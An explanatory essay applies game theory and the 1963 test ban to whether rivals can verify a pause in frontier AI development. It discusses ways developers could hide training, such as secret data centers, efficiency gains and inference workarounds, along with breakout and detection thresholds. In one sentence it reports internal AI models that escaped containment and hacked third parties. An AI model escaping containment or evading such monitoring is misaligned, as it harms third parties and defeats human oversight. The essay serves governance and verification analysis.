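# How much of AI progress rivals can see, and whether it is enough for reciprocal restraint

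## What reciprocal restraint is, and what each side has to see

Reciprocal restraint is a way for rivals to slow a competition that neither will leave on its own. One side takes a limited step back, then takes another only if it sees the other side match the first. The rivals may or may not write these steps into a treaty. Psychologists and political scientists developed much of the theory during the Cold War, with nuclear weapons in mind. People now discuss the same idea for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, where the rivals are a handful of companies and the governments of the United States and China.

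Reciprocal restraint depends on what each side can see, because a developer that cannot tell whether its rival has slowed down cannot make its own next step conditional on that. Rivals can follow some of each other's AI progress because it involves very large buildings full of machinery, but they have to guess at the ideas.

### The game behind it

The usual model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that two researchers at the RAND Corporation invented around 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other will choose. For two AI developers, cooperating means slowing down and defecting means carrying on at full speed. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, labeled the four payoffs with letters: T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the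 punishment of mutual defection, and S for the "sucker's payoff" of cooperating alone. With his numbers, one player's results look like this:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow down | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| You race | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival slows, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both slowed. Two conditions define the game. The payoffs must rank T > R > P > S, and R must exceed the average of T and S (here 3 against 2.5), so that the players cannot do as well by taking turns exploiting each other.

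Players have no way out of this if they meet only once or know which round will be the last. In a known last round neither has a reason to cooperate, so neither has one in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Cooperation becomes possible when they expect to meet again and do not know when the meetings will end. To find out how to play under those conditions, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a computer tournament. Fourteen entries and a random rule played one another, and the simplest entry, tit-for-tat, won. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto had submitted it. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod circulated the result and received sixty-two entries for a second tournament, which tit-for-tat also won. He attributed the success of such strategies to four properties: they avoid defecting first,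 answer a defection, forgive after answering, and behave clearly enough that the other player can recognize the pattern.

Axelrod's best-known historical example comes from the trenches of the First World War, where small units on both sides often held their fire, against orders, as long as the enemy did too. In 1915 British soldiers left the German ration wagons alone because the Germans could just as easily shell theirs. Axelrod attributes this restraint to the static front, which kept the same units facing each other for long periods. Unlike AI developers, the soldiers could also tell at once whether the other side had kept to the bargain, because nobody could miss a shell landing on the supply road.

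If a defection goes unseen, the cheat gains 2 points in each such round by collecting T instead of R, while the player who still cooperates loses 3 by getting S instead of R. Axelrod concluded that an arms control agreement can be stable only if violations are detected before they accumulate so far that retaliation no longer deters. Mistaking cooperation for cheating also does damage, because the player who makes that mistake will punish a rival that did nothing wrong.

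The model also assumes that there is always another round, which some people doubt for AI. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, a large enough lead might bring a lasting first-mover advantage, and a leader who expected that would have no incentive to let a rival watch. Patell and Guest (2026) make a related point in *Demonstrating Restraint*. States hold one another to their promises through repeated dealings, which works only if the others can still respond later. (By "restraint" they mean a state's commitment not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, which is different from the meaning here.) They also consider it far from clear that AI could give anyone such a decisive advantage, and a rival may believe that it would catch up in time. Either doubt is enough for states to expect another round.

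### Osgood's announced steps

Two players who both follow tit-for-tat and have both just defected will keep defecting, each copying the other. Rivals in an arms race start from that position. Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed a way out two decades before Axelrod's book. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a campus talk in which he argued that the habit of answering each build-up with another offered hope for reductions, because the great powers respond to whatever the other does. He named the scheme GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, and set it out in a 1962 book.

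Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a Portland magazine, reprinted six of his rules. A government should announce each step in public before taking it, present it as part of a deliberate policy, and invite the other side to respond in some form. It should take bigger risks only as the other side reciprocates. It should spread its steps over science, trade, law and arms, so that the opponent cannot predict the next one before it is announced. It has to be sincere, since allies and enemies will soon notice if it is not. If the other side does not respond at first, it should keep going for a considerable time, where a tit-for-tat player would go straight back to defecting, and keeping the steps small limits the risk of doing so.

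Matthew Bunn adds in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that a step must be small and reversible enough to leave the country safe, yet large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something has really changed. The hard requirement for AI is that the step be indisputable. Outsiders can check that a company has shut a data center, but if it stops using its newest model internally, which may be a larger sacrifice, they have only its word for it.

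### The test ban of 1963

Nuclear testing is the clearest historical case of rivals who managed to restrain only what they could see. In March 1958 the Soviet Union declared that it would stop testing if nobody else tested. That summer experts from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could cheat on a ban. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later released, describes what they agreed. An explosion in the air sends out pressure waves, a radio pulse and radioactive debris, which distant stations or aircraft can detect. An explosion deep underground sends out only seismic waves, which can resemble those of an earthquake. The experts designed a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, which would identify at least 90 percent of seismic events of five kilotons or more. The rest might still prompt as many as 100 requests for inspection a year.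 Only a site visit could prove that a deep explosion had not been an earthquake, and inspectors might have to drill many hundreds of feet for a sample.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then suspended testing from the end of October 1958, and none of them ran a full-scale test for nearly three years (Kimball and Boese 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). This reciprocal restraint without a treaty ended when Moscow announced in August 1961 that it was resuming tests. Kennedy ordered underground tests within days and atmospheric ones the following spring, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests.

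Negotiators had meanwhile been trying to turn the pause into a permanent ban, and underground tests were the obstacle. American scientists had calculated that setting off a bomb inside a huge cavity could weaken its seismic signal a hundredfold or more. The Soviet delegation dismissed this as an attempt to prevent agreement, according to the National Academies, while opponents of a ban in Washington used it to argue their case. Both sides came to accept that some on-site inspection would be necessary but disagreed over how much.

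The two sides moved much closer on the number of inspections. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow offered three a year in August 1960, when the United States was suggesting twenty. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send spies. Khrushchev returned to two or three in December 1962, believing that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four. Dean denied it, as the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records, and Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that Dean had mentioned only a number between eight and ten. By April 1963 the Soviets were offering three and the Americans were asking for seven. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev in a joint letter that this difference "should not be impossible to resolve" (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963).

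The two countries never resolved their dispute over inspections. On 10 June Kennedy announced that the United States would hold no atmospheric tests "so long as other states do not do so" (quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*). In July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, comparing the American assurances to a cat's promise to eat the mice and leave the bacon. The negotiators turned to the tests that each country could detect from its own territory. Within ten days they had a treaty that banned explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, but not underground, and required no inspections.

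The figures of seven and three visits were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, as the War on the Rocks article observes. No seismologist had calculated that seven were enough or three too few. Better instruments would have reduced the doubt, but each government would still have had to decide how much to accept.

It is less certain how far 1963 vindicates Osgood. Moscow matched Kennedy's speech quickly. Within five days Khrushchev had ordered a halt to strategic bomber production, and agreement on a hotline followed within another five. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, recalled in the 1980s that he himself had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Kennedy and Khrushchev had also just come through the Cuban missile crisis, which gave them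 reason enough to ease tensions. The episode is good evidence that enemies will match each other's visible steps, but it does little to show that anyone was following a plan.

Underground testing continued for three more decades. Kennedy had won the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his senior military commanders, by promising them an aggressive underground testing program. Kimball and Boese judge that the treaty cut fallout but did not hinder weapons development, and that it weakened public pressure for a full ban because the most visible part of the arms race had disappeared. An AI agreement that covered only what outsiders can count would encourage a similar shift toward work they cannot count.

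### What goes into frontier AI, and what shows

An observable input is one whose amount a rival can estimate without the owner's help. A hidden input is one that a rival cannot estimate without access, a leak or spying. Three of the things that frontier AI requires are largely observable:

- Chips are the specialized processors that supply compute, the amount of calculation available or used. Analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, one unit being the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Only a few firms design and manufacture them, so production and sales figures give a rough ceiling on what a rival can own.
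- Data centers are the buildings that house the chips, and satellites can photograph them along with their cooling equipment.
- Electricity runs both, and it requires substations, transmission lines or on-site generators that are hard to conceal at this scale.

The other four are mostly hidden:

- Algorithms are the methods by which a developer turns compute and data into a capable model. An improvement shows only when someone publishes or leaks it, or when a released model turns out better or cheaper than its likely compute would explain.
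- Data are the text, code, images and exercises from which a model learns. Licensing deals and copyright suits reveal some of the sources, and very little about what a company generates itself or throws away.
- Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before or without public release. It shows when the company reports it or when something goes wrong: the Center for American Progress, a think tank, points to recent internal models that escaped containment and hacked third parties.
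- Talent means the researchers and engineers. Hiring and publications are public clues to who works where, though not to what they are working on once they stop publishing.

The hidden inputs matter because they multiply the visible ones. Developers measure a training run, the long calculation that produces a model, in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Algorithmic progress means reaching the same capability with fewer operations, and effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that gain in efficiency. If a developer halves the FLOP of its training runs while its methods become twice as efficient, its effective compute stays the same, but an observer who counts chips and megawatts will report a 50 percent cut. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese researchers as "incredibly inventive" with far less computing power than their American counterparts. This is an impression,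 not a measurement, but it gives American observers a reason not to judge Chinese progress by chip counts.

### Capacity, activity and attainment

A rival may want to know the other side's capacity (how much it could do), its activity (what it is doing now), or its attainment (how far it has got). Evidence that settles one of these questions can leave the others open.

Chips, buildings and power lines are evidence of capacity, but much weaker evidence of activity, because a cluster looks the same from above whether it is serving paying customers, running permitted research, doing military work or training the next frontier model. The War on the Rocks article suggests that to establish what a cluster is computing, a monitor might need to know how the chips are connected, how heavily the operator uses them, what traffic crosses the network and what the workload is. Nearly all of that requires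 access, which exposes secrets. Attainment is easy to judge for released models because anyone can test them, but very hard to judge for unreleased ones.

The test ban required each government to know only about the other's activity, specifically whether it had exploded a bomb in the air. Neither had to know how good the other's warheads were. Reciprocal restraint in AI also depends first on activity, because each side needs to know at each step whether its rival has really slowed. But capacity determines how fast that rival could speed up again, and attainment determines how much it gives up by slowing. A company that pauses training the week after finishing its best model has given up little, and its competitors may not know that the model exists.

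### Two companies, two states

What rivals can see also depends on who they are. Two companies in one country can test each other's products, hire each other's staff and hear gossip from shared suppliers and investors. They have no satellites and cannot legally tap each other's networks, but their government can demand records from both and check each on the other's behalf. China already requires companies to register models and submit them for testing, the Carnegie Endowment notes, so its regulators can see things about Chinese developers that the developers cannot see about one another. A government could go further and place inspectors in laboratories and data centers, with authority to question employees and examine hardware, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes.

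Two states have no such authority above them. They have national technical means, which are a state's own ways of watching another without its permission, such as satellites and signals intelligence. These are better at finding buildings than algorithms. Anything more requires verification by consent, a process that gives each side justified confidence that the other is keeping to the rule. The War on the Rocks article sketches an arrangement in which each state would legally require its own laboratories to keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories. A government would therefore need a clear view of its own companies before it could promise another government anything about them.

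The two kinds of rivalry also affect each other. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as a measure of American state power. If Beijing sees companies that way, a pause that two American firms can confirm between themselves gives it no reason to slow down unless Chinese observers can confirm it too. Rivals outside an agreement are a further problem. France, which was not part of the 1958 testing moratorium, exploded its first atomic bomb in February 1960, while the other three nuclear powers had paused their tests.

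## Four positions on whether hidden progress defeats reciprocity

A developer or government takes a risk if it slows down without being able to see its rival's algorithms, data and internal models. Some people who have studied this risk think it ruins any deal. Others would control only chips, others would inspect research as well, and some would accept a good deal of ignorance. Few of them discuss step-by-step restraint under that name. Most have a treaty or a national law in mind, so applying their views to rivals who watch and match each other takes some interpretation.

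### Hidden progress defeats reciprocity

Suppose two developers both stop adding chips. Neither can now pull ahead by building, so each moves its money and engineers into work that still improves its AI and that the other cannot see, such as better training methods, better data, and using its own models to speed up research. Each knows the other has the same reason to do this but cannot tell how much the other is doing. The cautious assumption is that the other is doing a great deal, and a company that assumes so will do the same. Both keep to the freeze while the race continues, much as nuclear weapons development continued through underground tests after the 1963 test ban.

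Anthropic accepts the premise of this argument. In June 2026 it called for the world to have the option of a pause. As The New Indian Express reported in *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, it warned that a pause would be harder than nuclear arms control, because AI training is far easier to hide than a missile silo and the temptation to carry on quietly would be enormous. Anthropic did not conclude that a pause was impossible. It wanted companies in several countries to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could check, and it expected rivals to race ahead of any company that stopped alone.

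The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic. In their chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses of AI look almost identical and run through the same companies and systems, so a state can pass off a military project as a commercial one. A rival could find out only by inspecting those companies and systems from the inside. But an inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating also sees algorithms, training data and how the other side deploys its models, which could reveal military weaknesses. Each state therefore has to either expose itself or take the other's word. Vaynman and Volpe think that no improvement in political relations would remove this obstacle.

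The War on the Rocks article illustrates the point with an earlier comparison between missile silos and fermenters. Silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so satellites can count them without seeing inside. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and it may stand in a factory full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. A training cluster is easy to find, like a silo, but hard to interpret from outside, like a fermenter.

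This is a stronger argument about weapons than about speed. To check whether a rival's companies have stopped training bigger models, a government does not have to sort military uses from civilian ones, but it does have to learn what the companies' clusters are doing, and those clusters may hold military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe also assumed in 2025 that commercial competition would keep breakthroughs public. Nine months later, Anthropic was letting only a small number of vetted organizations use its Mythos model, although its existence was public knowledge.

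They do not give up on restraint altogether, either. They propose an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would agree on standards that make military AI recognizable, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies would join because governments would pay a premium for compliant products and shut others out of lucrative markets. If rivals could recognize each other's military AI, they might later agree to limit it.

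Jeremie Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, which published an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government in 2024. In an interview with Liron Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he made the narrower claim that nobody today has the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped. He expects an AI disaster to push the American and Chinese presidents into a deal, and he wants the enforcement tools ready before then. If he is right, concealment defeats reciprocity for now, but engineers could change that by building better verification technology.

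Harris rules out a formal treaty for a different reason: the US Senate would have to ratify it. Other writers also expect a deal to fail over politics, and better monitoring would not answer their objections. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten its trade to get a mutual one. Chinese researchers have answered American calls for a slowdown by asking for targeted safeguards instead, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026). People who object in this way are refusing openly, so a rival who wanted to change their minds would have to offer better terms.

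Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that Beijing favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They expect American companies to more or less obey a treaty because the law would make them, and the Communist Party to ensure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. But cheating would defeat reciprocal restraint only if the other side didn't see it or was unwilling to respond, because otherwise that side could stop restraining itself. Hitler announced German rearmament in 1935, so Versailles is a better example of unwillingness to respond than of concealment.

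### Visible compute is enough

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause" on training new frontier models. Three of them, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarized it in an article published in English by Mint and in Spanish as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. Fithian and Holliday explained it further in the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

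The proposal relies on the fact that running a finished model, which developers call inference, takes fewer kinds of operation than training one. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which restrict the operations that training needs. Some of these could have one approved model built into the circuit, including its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Such chips already exist but are a poor investment while new models replace old ones so quickly, and a pause would remove that drawback. Governments would find, register and monitor the old chips, and phase them out as the new ones arrived. Scientists who needed to train models could do so openly in internationally governed "scientific preserves". The group thinks that such a pause could last a decade or more.

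This would work without anyone seeing the hidden inputs. Researchers could keep inventing better ways to train models, but they would have nothing to train them on. Holliday adds that this holds even if the researcher is an AI, because a model could not train its successor on inference-only chips. Testing ideas also takes chips. Scher (2026) does not think chip controls are enough, but his *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* reports that, according to people in the industry, many ideas do well in small experiments and then fail in large ones. The paper also cites research finding that several of the most important innovations have different effects at small and large scale. A covert team without a big cluster would therefore have trouble telling its good ideas from its bad ones.

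The other premise is that a few governments can control the supply of chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship, and ASML depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins the parts. The paper concludes that governments could track production and, in the worst case, halt it, because a factory for frontier chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret.

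Fithian answers the worry about cheating by arguing that a violation large enough to matter would be hard to hide. Nobody may ever catch a person who trains a small model on one computer. But he estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, and that going well beyond that would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The cheat would have to pretend throughout that the chips were doing something else, such as serving customers. Fithian also says that China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone. And companies tend to declare expensive equipment, if only to claim the tax deduction, so there are already extensive records of the chips in use.

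Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday rely on the same logic as Axelrod. A state that could gain from cheating knows that others are watching and that it will lose the benefits of the agreement if the agreement collapses. Holliday says the paper assumes only that Washington and Beijing would each like to pause if confident that the other was pausing too, not that they trust each other. He thinks the United States could also pause alone for a while and that this might get China interested, which is close to what Osgood recommended.

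In *How to pace the US frontier*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project suggests a stopgap that needs no new chips. To enforce a temporary pause on improving models, including internal ones, a government could require companies to use all of their compute on inference for outside customers, leaving none for training. An auditor could then check for hidden training by adding up the compute used for those customers, but would need the company's records.

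Better methods are the main threat to all such schemes. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, compares a cap on compute to a cap on fuel, which works until someone builds a more efficient engine. Suppose a frontier run takes 100,000 chips today and better methods halve this number every year. The same run would then take about 3,000 chips after five years and about 100 after ten. Methods would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers could not run large experiments, but the number of chips needed would still fall. Eichengreen and his co-authors concede in the Mint article that cheating could become easier to hide as training grows more efficient, and they make the length of the pause depend on this.

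Inference is another way around limits on training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a user can get frontier-level results from a model trained below a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by sampling many answers, letting the model reason at length, or running it inside software that lets it plan and use tools. A hardwired pause would permit large amounts of inference, so the abilities of approved models could keep growing after training stopped, though it is hard to say by how much. Under the proposed pause, models would first have to be approved for safety, but a safety test measures a model only with the techniques that exist at the time.

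They name other weaknesses themselves. Leaders may lack the patience to sustain an agreement, countries would need a thorough census of existing chips, and the companies whose models won approval could become privileged monopolists.

### Research needs restricting and inspecting as well

Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI until someone can build it safely. Like other supporters of a halt, he accepts the premise that governments can control chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, says that stopping the production of new AI chips would be simple and that preventing a secret supply chain would take only minimal monitoring of a few suppliers. Scher objects that progress also comes from algorithms and data, and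 that work on those would continue.

Scher relies most on Peter Barnett's estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity. That is more than an ordinary household owns, but so little that Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. Over a long halt, a government could obey every rule on chips while a small team accumulated better methods. If the agreement then collapsed, or if the government had enough hidden chips, it could use all of those methods at once.

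Scher therefore wants to restrict the research too. He works from a draft international agreement that he and several colleagues wrote in 2025. It would cover research likely to advance frontier capabilities, possibly including the design of better AI chips, and research that could undermine the monitoring, such as ways of training one model across many scattered computers. Some of this work would be illegal and some would continue under supervision. OpenAI, for example, could keep selling access to its existing models but could not develop better ones. Scher does not say exactly what would be allowed. This is a serious gap because inspectors cannot check compliance with an undefined rule.

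*The Closing Window* (2026) similarly combines the two kinds of control. Governments would ban training runs above a set size, move all large clusters into monitored data centers, track new chips to make sure they go nowhere else, and restrict research that would defeat these measures. Inference on existing systems could continue, on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. If developers created systems that were, governments would have to monitor inference too, including on small clusters that could run them. Each year of delay may therefore add to what inspectors have to monitor.

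It is hard to check what a researcher is thinking about. Scher catalogs 28 possible mechanisms, most of which require cooperation, informants or access. It would help that only thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research, by his estimate, which is few enough to keep track of. Most of them would also stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative.

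Scher's best idea is to use the visible inputs to detect the hidden ones. A covert team that found a better training method on a small cluster would eventually want to use it on a large one, and under a halt inspectors would be watching nearly all the large clusters. They would review the code of each training run for methods unknown before the agreement, so a team that used its discovery there would reveal itself. This fails if the team has its own secret data center, and Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem.

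Scher expects that problem to get worse if AI systems take over the research. Today a covert project needs both chips and rare experts, and experts can talk or defect. Once models can do the experts' work, chips alone will be enough. But a government could monitor AI systems far more closely than people without raising the same legal and moral objections. He is uncertain how easily countries could verify limits on research.

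When rivals slow down in steps, whether hidden progress defeats reciprocity depends largely on how long the steps last. If both sides stop large training runs for six months, a side that secretly continues its research gains at most a few months' worth of ideas, many of them untested at scale. If they keep renewing the pause for ten years, those gains accumulate. A government could therefore start with chips alone and ask to inspect research only when renewing the pause, although Scher does not propose this and wants both from the start.

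### Restraint does not need full sight

Axelrod's players lose 3 points each time a rival cheats unseen, but they differ in how many such losses they can absorb. An analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, applies this idea to the United States. The author thinks Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, which people overlook when they assume that Chinese developers would keep going at the same rate and overtake American ones that slowed down. The author compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save energy. They train their models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation, copy methods that American researchers have already proven, and buy data and training exercises for much less a few months after American companies paid full price. Some of the progress also comes from theft.

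If the leader slows down, the follower has fewer new models to copy. Suppose that copying American models gives Chinese developers about six months of progress. If American companies then hold each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to copy, and the balance may hardly change. The author thinks limits on compute would reduce the lead more, but by a tolerable amount, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the one before. If the multiple were ten, a company that gave up half its chips would fall back by only about a third of a step. The author estimates that the United States is ahead by more than half a year, so slowing down would use up only part of the lead, and the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement.

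There are reasons for doubt. Chinese developers have been inventive with little compute, although the author points out that their innovations also reach American companies, which can run more experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic have also taken steps to make distillation harder. If those steps work, Chinese developers have already lost part of the benefit, and an American slowdown would take less away from them.

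The argument also fits reciprocity less well than it first appears to. A lead lets the United States absorb some cheating, but China, being behind, would have to slow down without that protection. The models that Chinese companies copy also show Beijing how far American developers have got. If American companies delayed releasing them, China would learn less from them and have less evidence that anyone had slowed down. The author does not count release delays as slowing down, since development would continue in the meantime.

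The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. A shared system for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves harder still. But he argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little. That may be true if the rival complies. But if systems that improve themselves do progress extremely fast, a rival that secretly ignored the limit would pull away quickly, and the other side would have less time to notice.

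One answer is to pause AI development earlier. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, borrows its main idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which limited uranium enrichment so that a dash for a bomb would take long enough for others to notice and respond. The post proposes limiting AI by the same reasoning. Each new model speeds up the development of the next, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system should take less time than the fifth before it. A pause at 60 percent of the way would therefore leave more time to catch a cheat than a pause at 80 percent. But nobody knows how to measure the percentage. If developers were at 80 percent when everyone assumed 60, inspectors would have less time than they had planned for.

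The War on the Rocks article proposes exchanging warnings instead of setting limits. In its main example, the United States and China would declare in advance any training run on covered chips above an agreed amount of computation. Each could train whatever it liked as long as it declared the run and let the other monitor it. Both would face fewer surprises and so have less reason to panic over a rumor. Each would need to know only that a large run was about to happen, not how the other's algorithms worked.

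According to the article, this is attractive only if both sides expect development to continue, neither believes a small temporary lead would become a lasting monopoly, and an emergency effort to catch up would cost more than secrecy is worth. Even under these conditions, a series of bare compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs large experiments, and a rival might work out much more by combining them with satellite images and hiring data. Runs below the threshold, which nobody would have to declare, would also achieve more as methods improve.

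An exchange of warnings does not restrain either side, so it falls short of the reciprocity Osgood and Axelrod described. It could still be a useful first step, because if each side had a record of the other's declared runs, either could announce that it would make fewer next year, and the other would know how to match the cut.

### Where the positions part

The pessimists disagree with almost everyone else about how much error reciprocity can tolerate. It makes sense to assume the worst about a rival's hidden work only if a modest undetected lead could be decisive. Vaynman and Volpe themselves do not think it could. They expect the major powers to reach milestones at nearly the same time, and any lead to be small and of uncertain duration. They object that inspection would expose too much, but that objection would be weaker if rivals could accept less inspection. Dodge and Hochberg think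 that China would turn cheating into a lasting advantage, which would leave reciprocity much less room for error.

People who would control only chips and people who would also inspect research disagree about what share of AI progress is hidden and how far that share could grow without large experiments. Barnett's estimate suggests that the early stages of developing an idea take very few chips, while reports of ideas that fail at scale suggest that the later stages take many. Scher himself says the public evidence does not settle how much a shortage of compute holds back research.

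Both groups' positions depend on how much compute a state could hide, but they can tolerate very different amounts. The hardwired pause can work even if many chips are missing, as long as nobody can secretly assemble the hundred thousand or more that a frontier run now takes. A ban on research could fail if only a few are missing. *How to Catch a GPU* takes the intermediate view that smuggling gets easier as the amount of compute that matters shrinks, but that chip tracking doesn't stop working at any particular cluster size. Better methods would shrink that amount year by year.

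The remaining disagreement is over whether anyone would agree to inspection. Vaynman and Volpe think states would refuse to expose their secrets. Scher assumes governments would be frightened enough to put auditors inside companies and criminalize some research. The hardwired pause would leave researchers alone, but it would need inspectors in chip factories and a register of existing chips. Holliday says the political will for even this may be the hardest part, though he thinks policymakers could change their minds quickly if an AI-enabled cyberattack crippled critical infrastructure.

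## How much undetected cheating reciprocity can survive

People disagree about whether hidden progress would ruin reciprocity partly because they disagree about how likely a rival must be to notice cheating before restraint becomes the better choice. Under Axelrod's payoffs, the required probability ranges from about one in nine to more than two in three, depending on how harshly each side responds to a violation and whether cheating can win the race outright.

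### The chance of detection that deters a cheat

Suppose two developers have both slowed down, and each has said it will go back to full speed for good if it notices the other cheating. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let q be the probability that a developer notices a period of cheating by the other, and let d be the weight a developer gives to the next period compared with this one. At d = 0.9, a point next period is worth 0.9 points now, either because the developer is impatient or because it sees a one-in-ten chance that the contest will be over by then.

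A developer that cheats for one period gains T − R. If its rival notices, it loses R − P in every later period, and the present value of that loss is d(R − P)/(1 − d). Cheating does not pay as long as the gain is no bigger than the loss multiplied by the chance of incurring it, which gives the condition:

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, a cheater gains 2 points and risks losing 18, so the chance of detection, q, must be at least 2/18, or about 11 percent, to deter cheating. The threshold is the same for a plan to cheat many periods in a row, because the cheater faces the same choice after each unnoticed period. A rival that misses eight violations out of nine can still deter cheating, provided its punishment is permanent.

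The threshold depends heavily on how much the players care about the future:

| Weight on the next period (d) | Chance of detection needed per period |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 100% |

A developer that expects the race to be decided within a period or two is near the bottom of this table, where even perfect monitoring barely deters it. The threshold also depends on how bad the players think racing is. If P were 2 instead of 1, so that an unrestrained race left each side only one point worse off than mutual restraint, the threshold at d = 0.9 would double to 22 percent. Governments that consider the race dangerous can therefore make do with worse monitoring than governments that consider it merely expensive.

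The q in the formula is the share of violations that the rival both notices and acts on. If a government's analysts spot 30 percent of violations but its leaders respond to only a third of those, q is 10 percent and the threat fails. Versailles illustrates this weakness.

### If a few unnoticed periods are enough to win

In the calculation above, a cheater that escapes notice gains 5 points and then faces the same risk again. Breakout is different because a cheater that stays hidden long enough takes a decisive lead and no longer has to fear punishment. Suppose this takes four unnoticed periods. If q is 11 percent, the rival misses all four with probability (8/9)⁴, or 62 percent, so it has only a 38 percent chance of catching the cheater in time. For a 90 percent chance, q must be about 44 percent.

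| Unnoticed periods needed to win | Chance of detection in time if q is 11% | q needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 68% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 8 | 61% | 25% |
| 12 | 76% | 17% |

The prize also makes cheating more tempting. Suppose the winner collects 5 points in every period from then on. An honest player's future is worth 30 points at d = 0.9, while a cheater with an 11 percent chance of being detected each period can expect about 38. Cheating stops being the better choice only when the detection chance, q, reaches about 22 percent, and a larger prize would raise that threshold.

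A government that trusts its rival to weigh the odds needs only enough detection to make cheating a bad bet, which takes a q of 22 percent in the four-period case. One that doubts this, or fears that the rival overestimates its own ability to hide, will want to catch the cheat in time whatever the rival was thinking, which takes 44 percent. A longer breakout time lowers the q needed for both, which is the appeal of pausing early, as the *AI breakout time* post proposed. If the same restraint started far enough back that a cheat needed twelve periods instead of four, a 17 percent chance of detection per period would give about the same chance of catching it in time as 44 percent does over four.

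### False alarms

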